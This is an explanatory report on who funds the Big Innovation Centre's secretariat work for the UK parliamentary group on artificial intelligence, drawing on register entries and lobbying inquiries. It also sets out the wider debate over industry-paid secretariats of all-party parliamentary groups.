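# Who pays for the secretariat of the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI: the Big Innovation Centre and its corporate members

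## How the parliamentary AI group is run and what its paying members receive

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is an informal group of MPs and peers in the UK Parliament who are interested in AI. The Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank, has been its secretariat since the group began in January 2017, running its meetings, publications and correspondence. Companies, universities and other organisations pay the Centre for this work. Some also sit on a board that advises the group on its programme.

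### APPGs and their secretariats

All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) are cross-party groups on a country or a subject. The House of Commons' Register of All-Party Parliamentary Groups (the Register) lists each group's officers, secretariat and outside benefits. It included 543 groups before Parliament dissolved in May 2024, according to *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers*, a King's College London guide for academics by Giulia D'Aquila. She writes that APPGs have no formal status and the government need not answer anything they publish, whereas select committees, which formally scrutinise the government, can summon witnesses and request documents, and the government must respond to their reports.

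The House of Commons Committee on Standards, which proposes and updates the rules for APPGs, listed the privileges of registration in *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023). A registered group may use the word "parliamentary" to describe its activities, display a special version of Parliament's portcullis emblem and book rooms on the parliamentary estate. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), since replaced, an unregistered group could not put "All-Party" or "parliamentary" in its name and had lower priority for meeting rooms.

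An all-party group's privileges do not include staff. MPs and peers are likely to lack the time and capacity to gather evidence on a group's topic themselves, as King's College London points out. From April 2009 to May 2010, under UK Parliament's *Staff working wholly or substantially for All-Party Groups*, MPs also could not use their staffing expenditure to pay anyone who spent more than a quarter of their paid time on such groups. A group that wants to meet regularly and publish reports therefore has good reason to look for outside help, and many do, according to the UK Parliament's *APPG officer roles* page. The help often comes from a charity. Crisis, a homelessness charity, has run the secretariat of the group on ending homelessness since 2018. A think tank runs the AI group's secretariat, and other organisations pay the think tank.

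### The Big Innovation Centre's work for the group

The Big Innovation Centre is a registered company. Its chief executive, Professor Birgitte Andersen, has been a director since July 2013, according to the Companies House record *BIG INNOVATION CENTRE LIMITED*. The AI group launched in January 2017, after an Extraordinary General Meeting in 2016, according to the Centre's web page *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a copy of the group's Register entry on the website Parallel Parliament, gives the date of its first registration as 29 March 2017.

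MPs and peers hold the group's offices. The co-chairs were the Labour MP Allison Gardner and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, according to the Big Innovation Centre's June 2026 brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The Centre does the day-to-day work. According to its 2023–24 programme, this includes delivering the group's programme, organising its outputs, "advocacy and outreach", and managing relations with stakeholders and partners. The staff list has two people on it, Andersen and a project coordinator.

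Most of this work is for evidence meetings, and the Centre plans at least six a year. They take place in Parliament, usually for an hour and a half in the early evening, and a parliamentarian chairs them. Speakers from companies, universities and elsewhere discuss a topic such as AI in education or telehealth. Afterwards the Centre writes a "Parliamentary Brief" for both Houses, with an overview of the meeting and the written evidence. It publishes the brief and a recording online.

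### How the money moves

An organisation that wants to support the group agrees a sponsorship or partnership with the Centre and pays the Centre, which then spends money on the group's activities. The Centre's 2023–24 programme listed the uses of sponsorship as research, publications, events, video recording, finding speakers, the website, communications, "policy impact" and operations. The group does not pay for the services it receives, and House of Commons rules treat them as a benefit in kind, meaning goods or services received instead of money, which the group must enter in the Register.

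Under the rules the Standards Committee proposed in 2023, a group has 28 days to register any outside organisation that provides its secretariat and, if a third party funds the work, the source of the funding. It must also give the approximate value in bands of £1,500, starting with £1,501 to £3,000. The AI group's entry for 2024, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, lists the organisations that pay the Centre "to act as the group's secretariat".

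Suppose, for example, that three firms pay the Centre £8,000, £4,000 and £3,000 for a service worth £15,000 to the group. The group would register one benefit in kind, in the £13,501 to £15,000 band, and name all three firms. A reader could see who paid and roughly what the service was worth, but not which firm paid most.

If money were given to the group itself, the group would register it as a financial benefit, with its value, and the officers would control it. Parallel Parliament's copy of the AI group's entry, last updated on 30 May 2024, lists no direct financial benefits. Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2026) records that Nick Smith, an MP answering for the House of Commons Commission in March 2026, quoted the current guidance that secretariats must not hold a group's funds and that only officers may have access to them. Sponsorship fees paid to the Centre are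 therefore the Centre's own income, although they pay for the group's activities.

### What each kind of participant gets

The word "member" has two meanings around the AI group. MPs and peers are parliamentary members and can vote at its meetings. Under the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' 2015 guide, a group could also admit outsiders as external members and charge them a fee, but it could not give them a vote. The Centre sells memberships that give access to a network it runs around the group on an online platform called Pavilion.

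A basic Pavilion account is free. It gave access to publications, videos, photos and online evidence meetings, according to the Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI)*, a flyer from 2021. Standard membership added priority booking for in-person events, including evidence meetings and the annual reception. Standard members could also post on the forum, add their own publications to the members' library and, under special rules, host fringe events, and the Centre listed them as official members. The Big Innovation Centre's *All Party Parliamentary Group on AI*, an undated flyer that the Centre uploaded in May 2023, lists standard membership at £250 a year or £500 for two years.

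The Big Innovation Centre now offers a similar status, called Associate, as one of the plans in its *Individual Membership*. Associates are invited to events before the public announcement and are listed in the group's directory alongside the chairs, vice-chairs and Advisory Board. The Centre also promises them unlimited access to its publications, library, videos and photos. But it says the reports, events calendar and membership lists are public anyway, so the main advantages of being an Associate seem to be early notice and visibility.

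Organisations can buy more than this. In the Big Innovation Centre's *Driving digital transformation with APPGs*, the Centre invites them to choose a membership, sponsorship or co-sponsorship package, and asks would-be corporate members to get in touch for details. Its offer to larger companies appears in the Big Innovation Centre's *Strategic Corporate Partnerships*. A strategic partner gets:

- representation on the Advisory Board, with its four meetings a year
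- a part in several policy roundtables and evidence discussions
- access to the annual programme of forums
- Associate places for up to four more colleagues

The Centre states no price there. In its 2023–24 programme, too, it asked anyone interested in the general sponsorship package to email the secretariat.

Reception partnerships are a separate offer. The Big Innovation Centre describes the group's receptions as networking events for around 200 "high-level attendees", usually held on the terrace of the House of Commons or House of Lords or at another prestigious London venue. It often organises them with an outside organisation, and they may include speeches and panel debates.

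The group's recordings and briefs are free, so people who pay nothing can still follow its work closely. Payment makes more difference to who can attend in person, and the top packages also let members regularly take part in discussing what the group should do next.

### The Advisory Board

The APPG AI has an Advisory Board of outside organisations. The Centre wrote in its 2023–24 programme that representatives of "our Partner organisations" sit on the board. The programme lists thirteen sponsors and thirteen board members, one from each sponsor.

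According to the same programme, the quarterly meetings are meant "to co-set strategy on topics" and to provide feedback on the group's output in the members' subject areas. On its website, the Big Innovation Centre describes the board as shaping strategy with the group's parliamentary officers. Board meetings last about an hour. In the Centre's 2026 calendar, each of the four is on the same day as an evidence meeting, so board members can easily attend both.

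The board's influence over the choice of topics is hard to judge because the Centre does not record who proposed each one. Some topics are close to the sponsors' business. In March 2024, the group planned an evidence meeting on AI in financial services and law, when law firms and professional services firms were among the sponsors, although that would be an obvious subject for any group on AI. Other sessions are less comfortable for industry. The description of a June 2026 meeting on young people's views begins "Billionaires and entrepreneurs drive the AI agenda", and a session for November 2027 is about AI and economic inequality. The officers share responsibility for the programme, and nothing in the Centre's documents suggests that the board can overrule them.

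The board has since grown and become more mixed. The June 2026 brochure lists twenty members. Thirteen come from companies and professional firms, including Meta, BT, Santander and Deloitte. Four are from universities, and the other three represent the British Standards Institution, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The Big Innovation Centre does not say in the brochure which of the twenty organisations pay. Board representation is still part of the strategic partnership package, but the exact match between sponsors and seats in 2023–24 does not prove that every organisation with a seat now pays.

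### The Centre's account of its appointment and funding

On the last page of the June 2026 brochure, the Centre describes itself as "appointed by the UK Parliament as the Group's Secretariat". It makes the same claim in its FAQ about the AI group and two others it has served, on blockchain and digital finance. This is misleading, because APPGs have "no official status within Parliament", according to the UK Parliament website, and the Standards Committee says they "are not official parliamentary bodies". Parliament makes rules for the groups and publishes the Register, but each group chooses whether to involve an outside organisation in its administration. It would be accurate to say that the AI group appointed the Centre. Elsewhere in the brochure, the Centre more accurately calls itself the group's appointed secretariat, without mentioning Parliament.

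The difference matters to a company considering paying, because appointment by Parliament would suggest an official tender or some kind of endorsement, and the rules on registering a secretariat contain neither. The Centre's brochure also calls the group the "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI within Parliament, which raises a similar problem. Select committees have a much stronger claim to authority, and King's College London notes that all APPGs cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for a general election.

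In the 2023–24 programme, the Centre wrote that the APPG AI is not supported by "the national budget, or tax payment" and is "sustained by sponsorship and membership". But the same document lists Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, among the thirteen sponsors. Innovate UK is part of the public research funder UK Research and Innovation. If it paid a fee like the other sponsors, some public money supported the group's work through the Centre.

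The statement could still be true in two ways. The Centre may have meant only that the group has no budget of its own from the government or Parliament, or Innovate UK may have supported the group without paying. The programme gives no amounts for any sponsor, and Parallel Parliament's copy of the group's Register entries for 2023 and 2024 does not include Innovate UK among the payers. This makes a cash payment for the secretariat less likely, but Innovate UK could have paid for something else, such as an event. The Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from November 2025, still listed Innovate UK's head of AI and machine learning as a member of the Advisory Board. By June 2026 the agency was no longer on the list.

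## Who has paid, according to the Register

Since January 2017, 33 organisations have paid the Big Innovation Centre to act as the AI group's secretariat, according to the group's entries in the Register. Most are companies, but they also include universities, a government agency and a non-profit research centre. Entries that list payers have between seven and 19 of them, and some entries, including the one for 2026, list none.

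### The entries from 2017 to 2026

Parallel Parliament's copy of the entries covers 2017 to 2024. It lists the dates and payers but not the value bands, so the table below has no values for those years. The later entries come from *APPG Register Changes*, a series in which the civic technology charity mySociety compares each edition of the Register with the one before.

| Period covered | Payers named | Value |
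|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2017 to 22 January 2018 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC | Not in the copy |
| 10 July 2017 to 9 July 2018 | None | Not in the copy |
| 10 July 2018 to 9 July 2019 | None | Not in the copy |
| 10 July 2019 to 9 July 2020 | None | Not in the copy |
| 13 January 2020 to 12 January 2021 | Microsoft, Oracle, Blue Prism, Dufrain, Omni Telemetry, Megger Group, Rialto, Deloitte, PwC, CMS Cameron McKenna Nabarro Olswang (CMS), Osborne Clarke, British Standards Institution, Creative England | Not in the copy |
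| 13 January 2021 to 12 January 2022 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC | Not in the copy |
| 13 January 2022 to 12 January 2023 | The same seven as in 2021 | Not in the copy |
| 13 January 2023 to 12 January 2024 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC | Not in the copy |
| 13 January 2024 to 12 January 2025 | The same seven as in 2023 | Not in the copy |
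| 21 October 2024 to 20 October 2025 | BT Group, Capgemini, Cognizant, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, CMS, Osborne Clarke, Deloitte, EY, Santander, Brunel University London, Queen Mary University of London, Innovate UK, British Standards Institution, Centre for the Governance of AI, AMI Limited, Favom, Uptitude, WindWorkX | £90,001–91,500 |
| 26 January 2026 to 20 October 2026 | None | £49,501–51,000 |

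The three entries that begin in July 2017, 2018 and 2019 describe the benefit only as "Secretariat" and list the Centre as its source. Another entry from July 2017 covers evidence gathering, research, printing, workshops and panels, and also names no payers. Because the first entry ran until January 2018, the period without named payers lasts almost two years, from 23 January 2018 to 12 January 2020. The entries don't show whether the Centre met the cost from its own income in that time or sponsors went on paying.

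In January 2020 the group listed the same 13 payers in two entries, one for the secretariat and the other for "ad hoc running costs", which covered publishing and printing, external venues, online presence and travel. Microsoft and Oracle were among the 13, but neither appears in any other entry. A year later seven of the 13 had gone and Capita had joined.

A few payers have stayed much longer. Deloitte appears in every entry that names payers. So does CMS, counting Olswang, the law firm that merged into it in 2017. PwC appears in each of these entries until January 2024 but is not among the 19 in October. Barclays, BP, KPMG and Oxford University appear only in the first entry.

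The January 2024 entry was due to last a year, but the group ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved that May. Its successor in the new Parliament held its annual general meeting on 21 October 2024, and the entry with 19 payers starts that day. The 19 include six of the seven earlier payers and 13 new organisations.

The group registered this entry on 6 November 2024. It appears as a new benefit in mySociety's comparison of the June and July 2025 editions, as do many other groups' old benefits, because mySociety's data had changed.

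### The 19 payers of 2024–25

The 19 payers can be sorted roughly by type:

- technology and telecoms: BT Group, Capgemini, Cognizant, Duolingo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise
- professional services: the law firms CMS and Osborne Clarke, and the accounting and consulting firms Deloitte and EY
- finance: Santander
- universities: Brunel and Queen Mary
- public and standards bodies: Innovate UK and the British Standards Institution
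- non-profit research: the Centre for the Governance of AI
- less well-known names, apparently all businesses: AMI Limited, Favom, Uptitude and WindWorkX

Some of these could be classified differently, since Capgemini and Cognizant, for instance, sell consulting as well as technology. By this count, about 14 of the 19 are businesses and five are not.

The best-known developers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do not appear in any of the group's entries that name payers, and Microsoft appears only in 2020. Most of the companies that paid in 2024–25 use AI, build it into their products or advise clients about it. "Big Tech" is therefore a poor description of these payers, though they still have an interest in how Parliament treats AI.

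The 2024–25 entry is the first to name Innovate UK, a government agency, as a payer. For that year at least, the agency paid part of the cost of the secretariat, so the Centre's earlier statement that the group was not supported by "tax payment" was no longer accurate.

### What the registered value means

The registered value averages between about £4,740 (£90,001 divided by 19) and £4,820 (£91,500 divided by 19) for each of the 19 organisations. The Register gives no individual sums, so the payments may have been unequal. For example, if the total was £91,000, one organisation could have paid £37,000 and the other 18 £3,000 each.

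Treating the average as a price is also a problem because the registered value is an estimate of what the service is worth to the group, and the Centre's receipts could be higher or lower. For example, the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group's *APHG agm result form 2026*, published by Policy Connect, a think tank that runs several secretariats, contains the group's estimate of "the financial value of the staff time donated" and a value band for the coming reporting year. It does not report how much the funders paid.

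The AI group registered the £90,001–91,500 band 16 days into the twelve months the entry covers, so the figure must have been at least partly a forecast. The entry still listed the same names and band when it came off the Register in early 2026.

A change to the manufacturing group's entry is even clearer evidence that the registered values do not change with the money received. In October 2025 the group added three further education organisations to its 16 funders, as mySociety recorded, but its value band stayed the same. The new funders presumably paid something, so either their money replaced someone else's, it paid for things outside the estimate, or nobody revised the estimate.

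The AI group's figure of £91,500 may also leave out some of what sponsors pay for, so the Centre's total income from work connected with the group could be higher. In 2020 the group registered running costs such as printing and venues separately from the secretariat. The 2024–25 entry covers only the secretariat, and the Centre also sells reception partnerships and individual memberships.

Groups that take money directly have to report it more precisely. The beer group's entry lists each brewer's contribution, such as £4,950 from Heineken in December 2025, according to mySociety. The engineering group's entry lists £5,000 each from Thales, Sizewell C and others. These sums are close to the AI group's average, but these two entries show what each company gave.

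### How the value compares with other groups

In the July 2025 Register, the AI group's secretariat was among the more valuable but not exceptional. The table compares it with three other secretariats that also had several outside funders. Policy Connect ran all three at the time.

| Group | Funders | Registered value | Average per funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 7 | £127,501–129,000 | about £18,200–18,400 |
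| Assistive and accessible technology | 24 | £111,001–112,500 | about £4,630–4,690 |
| Artificial intelligence | 19 | £90,001–91,500 | about £4,740–4,820 |
| Manufacturing | 16 | £48,001–49,500 | about £3,000–3,090 |

The assistive technology group is the closest match, with a similar mix of companies, universities and charities and almost the same average. Microsoft is one of its funders. The carbon monoxide group has far fewer funders, mostly gas networks and gas industry bodies, so its average is nearly four times as high.

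Secretariats can reach such values without company money. Grant-making foundations funded one worth £147,001–148,500 for the group on anti-corruption and responsible tax. Many groups' secretariats were in the lowest band, £1,501–3,000, including Carers UK's work for the group on carers. The group on blockchain technologies, whose subject is closer to AI, registered £19,501–21,000 for the British Blockchain Association's services.

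These values are a poor measure of how much work each secretariat does, because they depend heavily on who does the work and how they cost their time. The carbon monoxide group later moved from Policy Connect to Palace Yard Events, a company. mySociety's comparison from February 2026 shows the value of the group's secretariat falling by about 60 per cent, to £49,501–51,000, although six of its seven funders stayed. The new secretariat may be doing less work, or it may be cheaper.

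### The entry for 2026

The 19-payer entry expired on 20 October 2025 but stayed on the Register into January 2026. The group held its next annual general meeting on 26 January. By the edition of 23 February, the old entry had gone and the group had no registered benefits. On 30 March the group registered a new benefit, which mySociety found in the April edition. The new entry lists the Big Innovation Centre as the source, £49,501–51,000 as the value and only "Secretariat" as the description, with no payers named.

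The new value is much lower partly because the entry covers only 268 days. At the same rate, a full year would be worth roughly £67,400 to £69,500, about a quarter less than in 2024–25. If the group meant the figure to cover the whole twelve months to October 2026, the fall would be about 45 per cent.

A gap in the dates is a reason to take that second possibility seriously. No entry covers the 97 days from 21 October 2025 to 25 January 2026. The Big Innovation Centre probably did not stop work, because its November 2025 brochure still described it as the group's appointed secretariat. The new entry begins on the day of the annual meeting, as the 2024 entry did, and ends when a normal yearly entry would have. The group may have simply used the meeting date as the start. Other groups avoided a gap. For example, the group on children, whose previous entry covered the same dates as the AI group's,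 began its new one on 21 October 2025.

The missing names matter more to a reader than the missing weeks. An entry that says only "Secretariat" is normal when an organisation does the work at its own expense, as the Centre may be doing with its income from memberships and events, but it does not prove that nobody else is paying. The group on data centres also began 2026 with an entry that said only "Secretariat", worth £24,001–25,500. In May it changed the entry to say that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying iNHouse Communications to do the work, and it raised the value to £39,001–40,500, as mySociety recorded.

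The AI group had made no such change by the edition of 29 June 2026. Other groups with several funders named them when they renewed. The assistive technology group, for example, listed 22 for the year from October 2025. The most recent public list of the AI group's payers is therefore the one from 2024.

### Sponsors and board members missing from the Register

The Centre's own lists of supporters do not match the Register. In September 2023 the Big Innovation Centre named 13 sponsors in its programme for the group. The Register entry for that year listed seven payers, six of which were also on the Centre's list. The entry did not list the other seven sponsors, including Innovate UK, as payers.

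The differences between the two lists could have innocent explanations. The Register entry dates from January and the programme from September, so some sponsors may have joined in between, and the one payer missing from the programme may have left. Some sponsors may have given a venue, speakers or staff time instead of money, or paid for a reception or a publication rather than the secretariat.

Late joining does not fully explain the mismatch, because the January 2024 entry lists the same seven payers as the January 2023 entry. Anyone who joined in the spring or summer of 2023 and was still paying for the secretariat in January 2024 should have been on the later list. At least some of the seven seem more likely to have given other kinds of support, although the group may also have carried the old list forward. The mismatch does not show that the group broke any rule.

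The Big Innovation Centre's June 2026 brochure lists Meta and the Future of Life Institute as members of the Advisory Board, but neither appears as a payer in any of the group's Register entries. The Register therefore shows no payment from either for the secretariat in the years up to October 2025. It doesn't show whether either has paid in 2026, because the current entry names no payers.

Other members of the 2026 board, including BT, Santander, Deloitte, the British Standards Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were registered payers in 2024–25. Meta and the Institute may now pay too, but a board seat is weak evidence that they do. In 2023 all 13 sponsors had seats, and the Register listed fewer than half of them as payers.

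## The case against industry-paid secretariats, and the replies

Critics of industry-paid secretariats argue that companies with a stake in a policy buy influence over it, or at least prestige, when they pay for a group's secretariat. They say that the secretariat helps decide what the group discusses, who speaks to it and what its reports recommend, and that the word "parliamentary" gives those meetings and reports an authority that a company's own publications lack.

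The Standards Committee accepted much of this in its April 2022 report, *All-Party Parliamentary Groups: improving governance and regulation*. It warned that APPGs, if left unchecked, "could represent the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies effectively buying access to parliamentarians and influence over them. It repeated the warning a year later. The Committee described corporate influence as a risk and saw a "real possibility" that commercial lobbying had led to the creation of some groups. It went further on hostile foreign states, saying there was evidence that the risk had "already materialised".

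### Who pays, and how much

In early 2022 the news website openDemocracy and the Guardian published the best-known estimate of company money in APPGs. The private sector gave £13 million of the £25 million donated since 2018, according to openDemocracy's *Weapons makers and private firms donate £13m to get exclusive access*. The donors included arms manufacturers, healthcare firms and large technology companies. One lobbying firm, HealthComms Consulting, ran six groups that recorded £250,000 of support in a year, mostly from private healthcare companies.

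The £13 million covers more than secretariats. openDemocracy's examples include cash given to groups, such as £256,000 from arms companies to the armed forces group, as well as money for consultancies that run groups. The Register gives the value of donated services only in bands, so any total that includes them is approximate. By openDemocracy's count, almost half of the £25 million came from outside the private sector.

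An analysis from the end of 2019 found much less outside funding, 198 cases worth £1,517,997, according to Transparency International UK's *Submission to the Standards Committee Inquiry into All Party Parliamentary Groups*. The £25 million works out at roughly £6 million a year, about four times as much. IFC Review's *UK informal groups of MPs given 20m from external organisations since 2019* gives a later total that is closer to openDemocracy's. The number of groups was rising, but too slowly to explain a fourfold difference, so the researchers were probably counting different things, such as cash alone in one case and cash plus services in another.

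Sources agree more closely on how many groups lobbyists run. openDemocracy's *Corporations pump £13m into APPGs* reports more than 100, at least 13 per cent of the 755 groups that existed at the time. In the Committee on Standards' *Oral evidence* (2021), Jon Gerlis of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations put the share at about 15 per cent. Neither figure necessarily includes think tanks with corporate sponsors, such as the Big Innovation Centre.

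The two sides disagree mostly about what happens after a secretariat has been paid for. Few people on either side deny that the payers have their own interests. Sir Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative member of the Committee, told Gerlis that he could not think why a company, charity or trade union would fund a secretariat except to advance its own interests, and that it would be misusing its funds if it had any other reason. His point applies to the universities and non-profits that have paid for the AI group's secretariat as well as to the companies. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption organisation, accepts that lobbying through APPGs "can benefit Parliament".

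### How far a secretariat shapes a group's work

The clearest example of a company shaping a group's output is a 2019 report on E10, a petrol that contains more bioethanol than the standard petrol of the time. The APPG for British Bioethanol published the report and urged ministers to introduce the fuel "as swiftly as possible". openDemocracy's *Calls for lobbying crackdown after we expose £13m 'backdoor' to MPs* says that Ensus, a bioethanol company, paid for the report and that its staff helped to research and write it. The report mentioned Ensus many times and quoted its commercial director.

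People who run secretariats also say they shape what groups do, and see this as part of their value. In the Committee on Standards' *Oral evidence* (2022), Marisa Heath, who runs the animal welfare group's secretariat, said she brought puppy farming to its members' attention in 2010, years before Parliament took it up. She thought a good secretariat should be the group's "ears on the ground". A secretariat with commercial funders could likewise draw members' attention to subjects that suit its funders.

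Defenders of industry-paid secretariats say that MPs and peers make the final decisions. Natascha Engel, then the new chief executive of Policy Connect, told the Committee that her organisation asks all its funders to sign a code under which parliamentarians set the agenda and have editorial control of reports. Policy Connect publishes its *Code of Governance*. The Antisemitism Policy Trust, a charity, has a similar written agreement with the group it serves.

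Such agreements only work if the officers pay attention, and some do not. In 2021 Jenkin told colleagues that he was probably an officer of groups whose names he could not remember, because he never gave them any time. Harry Rich, the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, said many officers were "not particularly engaged". One MP held 53 officer posts in 2019, according to Transparency International UK. An officer with that many posts is unlikely to check how a secretariat chose its speakers.

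The AI group's sponsors give their views on topics through the Advisory Board, which is more formal than an occasional suggestion from a funder but easier for outsiders to see.

### What the parliamentary name adds

Journalists often describe an APPG's report as the work of "a group of MPs", the same phrase they use for a select committee's report. Jenkin gave the BBC as an example at the Committee on Standards hearing in September 2021. Harriett Baldwin, a Conservative MP who chaired two APPGs, worried that a report could seem to have Parliament's official endorsement when it reflected one group's niche interest.

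APPG reports must carry a notice about their status on the front. Transparency International UK welcomed the groups' separate portcullis emblem but thought many people outside Westminster would miss the distinction. A survey of 2,000 members of the public by Gerlis's institute supports this, since only one in ten had any idea what APPGs were. People who only hear about a report on the news also don't see the notice on its cover.

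Ministers and civil servants know the difference between an APPG and a select committee. Appearing to have Parliament's authority therefore probably helps a company most with people who don't know the difference, such as its customers and investors. The company can benefit even if no minister reads the group's report.

Chris Bryant, the Labour MP who chaired the Standards Committee, was troubled by groups driven by an outside commercial interest, with the word "parliamentary" added on top. In his article *MPs should run a mile from groups controlled by lobbyists*, he advised MPs to avoid such groups, though he also wrote that APPGs "provide a great service". In its 2022 report, his committee warned that a group could become a "parliamentary front" for a company and that there were "few, if any, safeguards", as IFC Review reported.

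### Access and influence

Some secretariats have openly offered access for money. In 2021 Gerlis told the Committee on Standards about a sponsorship proposal from the secretariat of the APPG on longevity. It offered three two-year tiers, which differed in how many meetings sponsors could attend, and the top tier started at £100,000. Bryant called this "quite high up there on the badness register". According to openDemocracy, the group later told the BBC that it had dropped the scheme and that no sponsor had ever taken part, so the case is evidence only of an attempt to sell access.

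Companies have bought cheaper packages from other groups. openDemocracy found that technology companies paid up to £5,000 to become corporate members of the group on the internet, communications and technology. A group on defence technology, set up in November 2024, offered sponsors "opportunities to network with MPs and policymakers" for £1,499 and closer involvement for £5,000, according to Democracy for Sale's *Controversial MPs' group shuts down after Israeli arms cash probe*. The Register's value bands start at £1,501, just above the lower price. mySociety's *WhoFundsThem Update* (2025) points out that groups may still charge outsiders for membership.

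Engel denied that Policy Connect sold access. She told the Committee on Standards that anyone could attend its groups' meetings and that funders paid what they could, in some cases only £175 a year. But when a member asked whether those who paid much more were more involved, she answered, "They can be." Jenkin thought the money did get funders access to a group. Engel replied that the money paid for policy experts and that nobody was buying meetings with individual MPs or ministers.

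The AI group's recordings and briefs are open to everyone, but the Big Innovation Centre's paid packages offer different levels of involvement, up to a seat on the Advisory Board. The Centre would find it hard to argue, as Engel did, that payment makes no difference to access. It markets its groups as a "unique opportunity" for industry and academics to take part in policymaking.

Influence is much harder to prove than access. openDemocracy reported that groups had repeatedly lobbied for causes that benefited their private donors. The donors' money may have changed what the groups did, or companies may choose to fund groups whose members already agree with them. Jenkin described the second from his own experience, saying that an MP believes in a cause and then finds a sympathetic organisation to help. Either way, the records of donations and parliamentary questions would often look the same.

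Even the bioethanol case is inconclusive. The group lobbied for E10 and the government introduced it, but ministers may have had their own reasons. To show that the report mattered, one would need to know what ministers would have done without it.

The Committee had trouble finding direct evidence too. In September 2021 Michael Maguire, a lay member, told Alex Runswick of Transparency International UK that he had heard many assertions of risk and wanted examples of harm. She mentioned concerns about defence groups and University of Bath research on drug companies and health groups, and offered to send more. Her best-documented case was about a foreign government. Politicians and their staff had made 111 visits to Azerbaijan in ten years, and the state or bodies connected to it had paid for most of them. Bryant said the evidence was "a bit thin" for major changes. His committee issued its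 warning about the next great scandal seven months later.

### The case for keeping outside secretariats

The most practical argument for outside secretariats is that APPGs, unlike select committees, have no clerks to do their administrative work. Engel, a former Labour MP and Deputy Speaker, said MPs' offices would do little else if they had to provide all the administration. Liam Herbert of the Public Relations and Communications Association argued that outside secretariats save public money. Francis Ingham, the association's chair at the time, blamed Parliament for the arrangement, telling openDemocracy that groups without Parliament's support would inevitably depend on third parties.

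Secretariats also bring knowledge. The National Museum Directors' Council, whose members are mostly charities and public bodies, runs the museums group, probably for less than £10,000 a year in staff time and events. Its representative, Suzie Tucker, told the Committee on Standards that it gives parliamentarians a direct link to people who run museums. Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust said his staff could answer technical questions an MP would otherwise have to research.

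Expertise is a weaker argument for letting interested companies pay for the secretariat than cost is. A company can share what it knows by speaking at a meeting or sending in written evidence, without funding the secretariat. But without outside money, many groups would have to do less or find public funding.

The Government made a different argument in its September 2022 reply to the Committee. It welcomed more transparency about funding but objected to a ban on all outside secretariats because this would cut regular contact with people outside Parliament. It also warned that heavy rules could lead groups to deregister. A deregistered group would lose the parliamentary name, but its Register entry, which shows the public who paid, would also disappear. The House of Commons Committee on Standards recorded that the APPG on fair business banking urged caution about rules that would fall hardest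 on groups with little money. The Committee found little support in either House for barring outside secretariats, and proposed barring only those that foreign governments provide or fund.

The Leader of the House also defended APPGs on grounds of fairness. A written answer on Parallel Parliament welcomed the access they give to organisations and people who might otherwise have none. This argument is convincing for a patients' charity or a small campaign, but less so where the closest involvement costs thousands of pounds. Gerlis, whose institute represents lobbyists and opposes a ban on commercial secretariats, said that officers must make sure competing voices take part, "not just those that can afford to".

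Herbert added that a ban on commercial secretariats might push companies towards free help, which is harder to trace. The AI group's entries give this some support. The group named seven payers in 2021, when, according to Gerlis, the rules only encouraged groups to name a secretariat's sponsors. Its 2026 entry presents the service as the Centre's own and names no payers.

### The Registrar's inquiry into the Big Innovation Centre

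One official body, the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, has investigated the Big Innovation Centre. The Registrar enforces a 2014 law that requires consultant lobbyists to register and declare their clients every quarter. The legal definition is narrow. A person or company qualifies only if it is registered for VAT and communicates on behalf of a paying client with a minister, a permanent secretary (the top civil servant in a department) or someone equivalent.

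Rich, the Registrar, explained to the Committee on Standards in 2021 how this applies to APPGs. If a secretariat drafts a letter to a minister and the group's chair sends it, the secretariat has done no registrable lobbying, but if the secretariat sends the same letter with a note saying the letter is from the chair, that is registrable. The secretariat would then declare as its clients the group and, in many cases, the organisations that fund the secretariat.

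The inquiry began with a Guardian article of 9 May 2023 about an event of the APPG on blockchain, which the Centre also served. RNA News' *Unlicensed 'bank' CEO's Commons invite stokes access concerns* probably reproduces part of that article. The chief executive of Bandenia Challenger Bank, an unregulated "bank" with no UK licence, had spoken at the group's inquiry into regulation in December 2022. Publicity for the group's inquiry used Parliament's portcullis logo.

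The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* (2023) sets out what followed:

- **19 May:** The Registrar wrote to the Centre about the duty to register and asked about its communications for clients.
- **8 June:** Having had no reply, he sent the letter again.
- **20 June:** He wrote to the blockchain group's former vice-chair, who emailed the Centre the next day and asked it to respond.
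- **18 July:** He sent the letter a third time. The Centre answered that a proper response would come in the next few days.
- **10 August:** He sent a formal investigation letter.
- **5 September:** After another silence, he issued a formal Information Notice.
- **26 September:** The Centre replied by email.
- **3–9 October:** The Centre answered two follow-up questions, one of them about an APPG's contact with ministers.
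- **23 October:** The Registrar closed the investigation.

The Centre took 130 days from the first letter to give a substantive reply. The Registrar published no explanation for the delay. The Centre then answered his further questions within three days.

He decided that, "based on assurances received", the Centre had done no unregistered consultant lobbying. The Centre had told him in writing that the groups' parliamentary officers handled all communications with ministers. The decision therefore covers its work for the AI group as well as the blockchain group. But the decision relies on the Centre's own statements, since the published chronology lists only correspondence and no inspection of the Centre's records.

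The Centre's answer also makes it unusual. In 2021 Rich expected most outside secretariats to need to register, because the vast majority would be paid to communicate with ministers.

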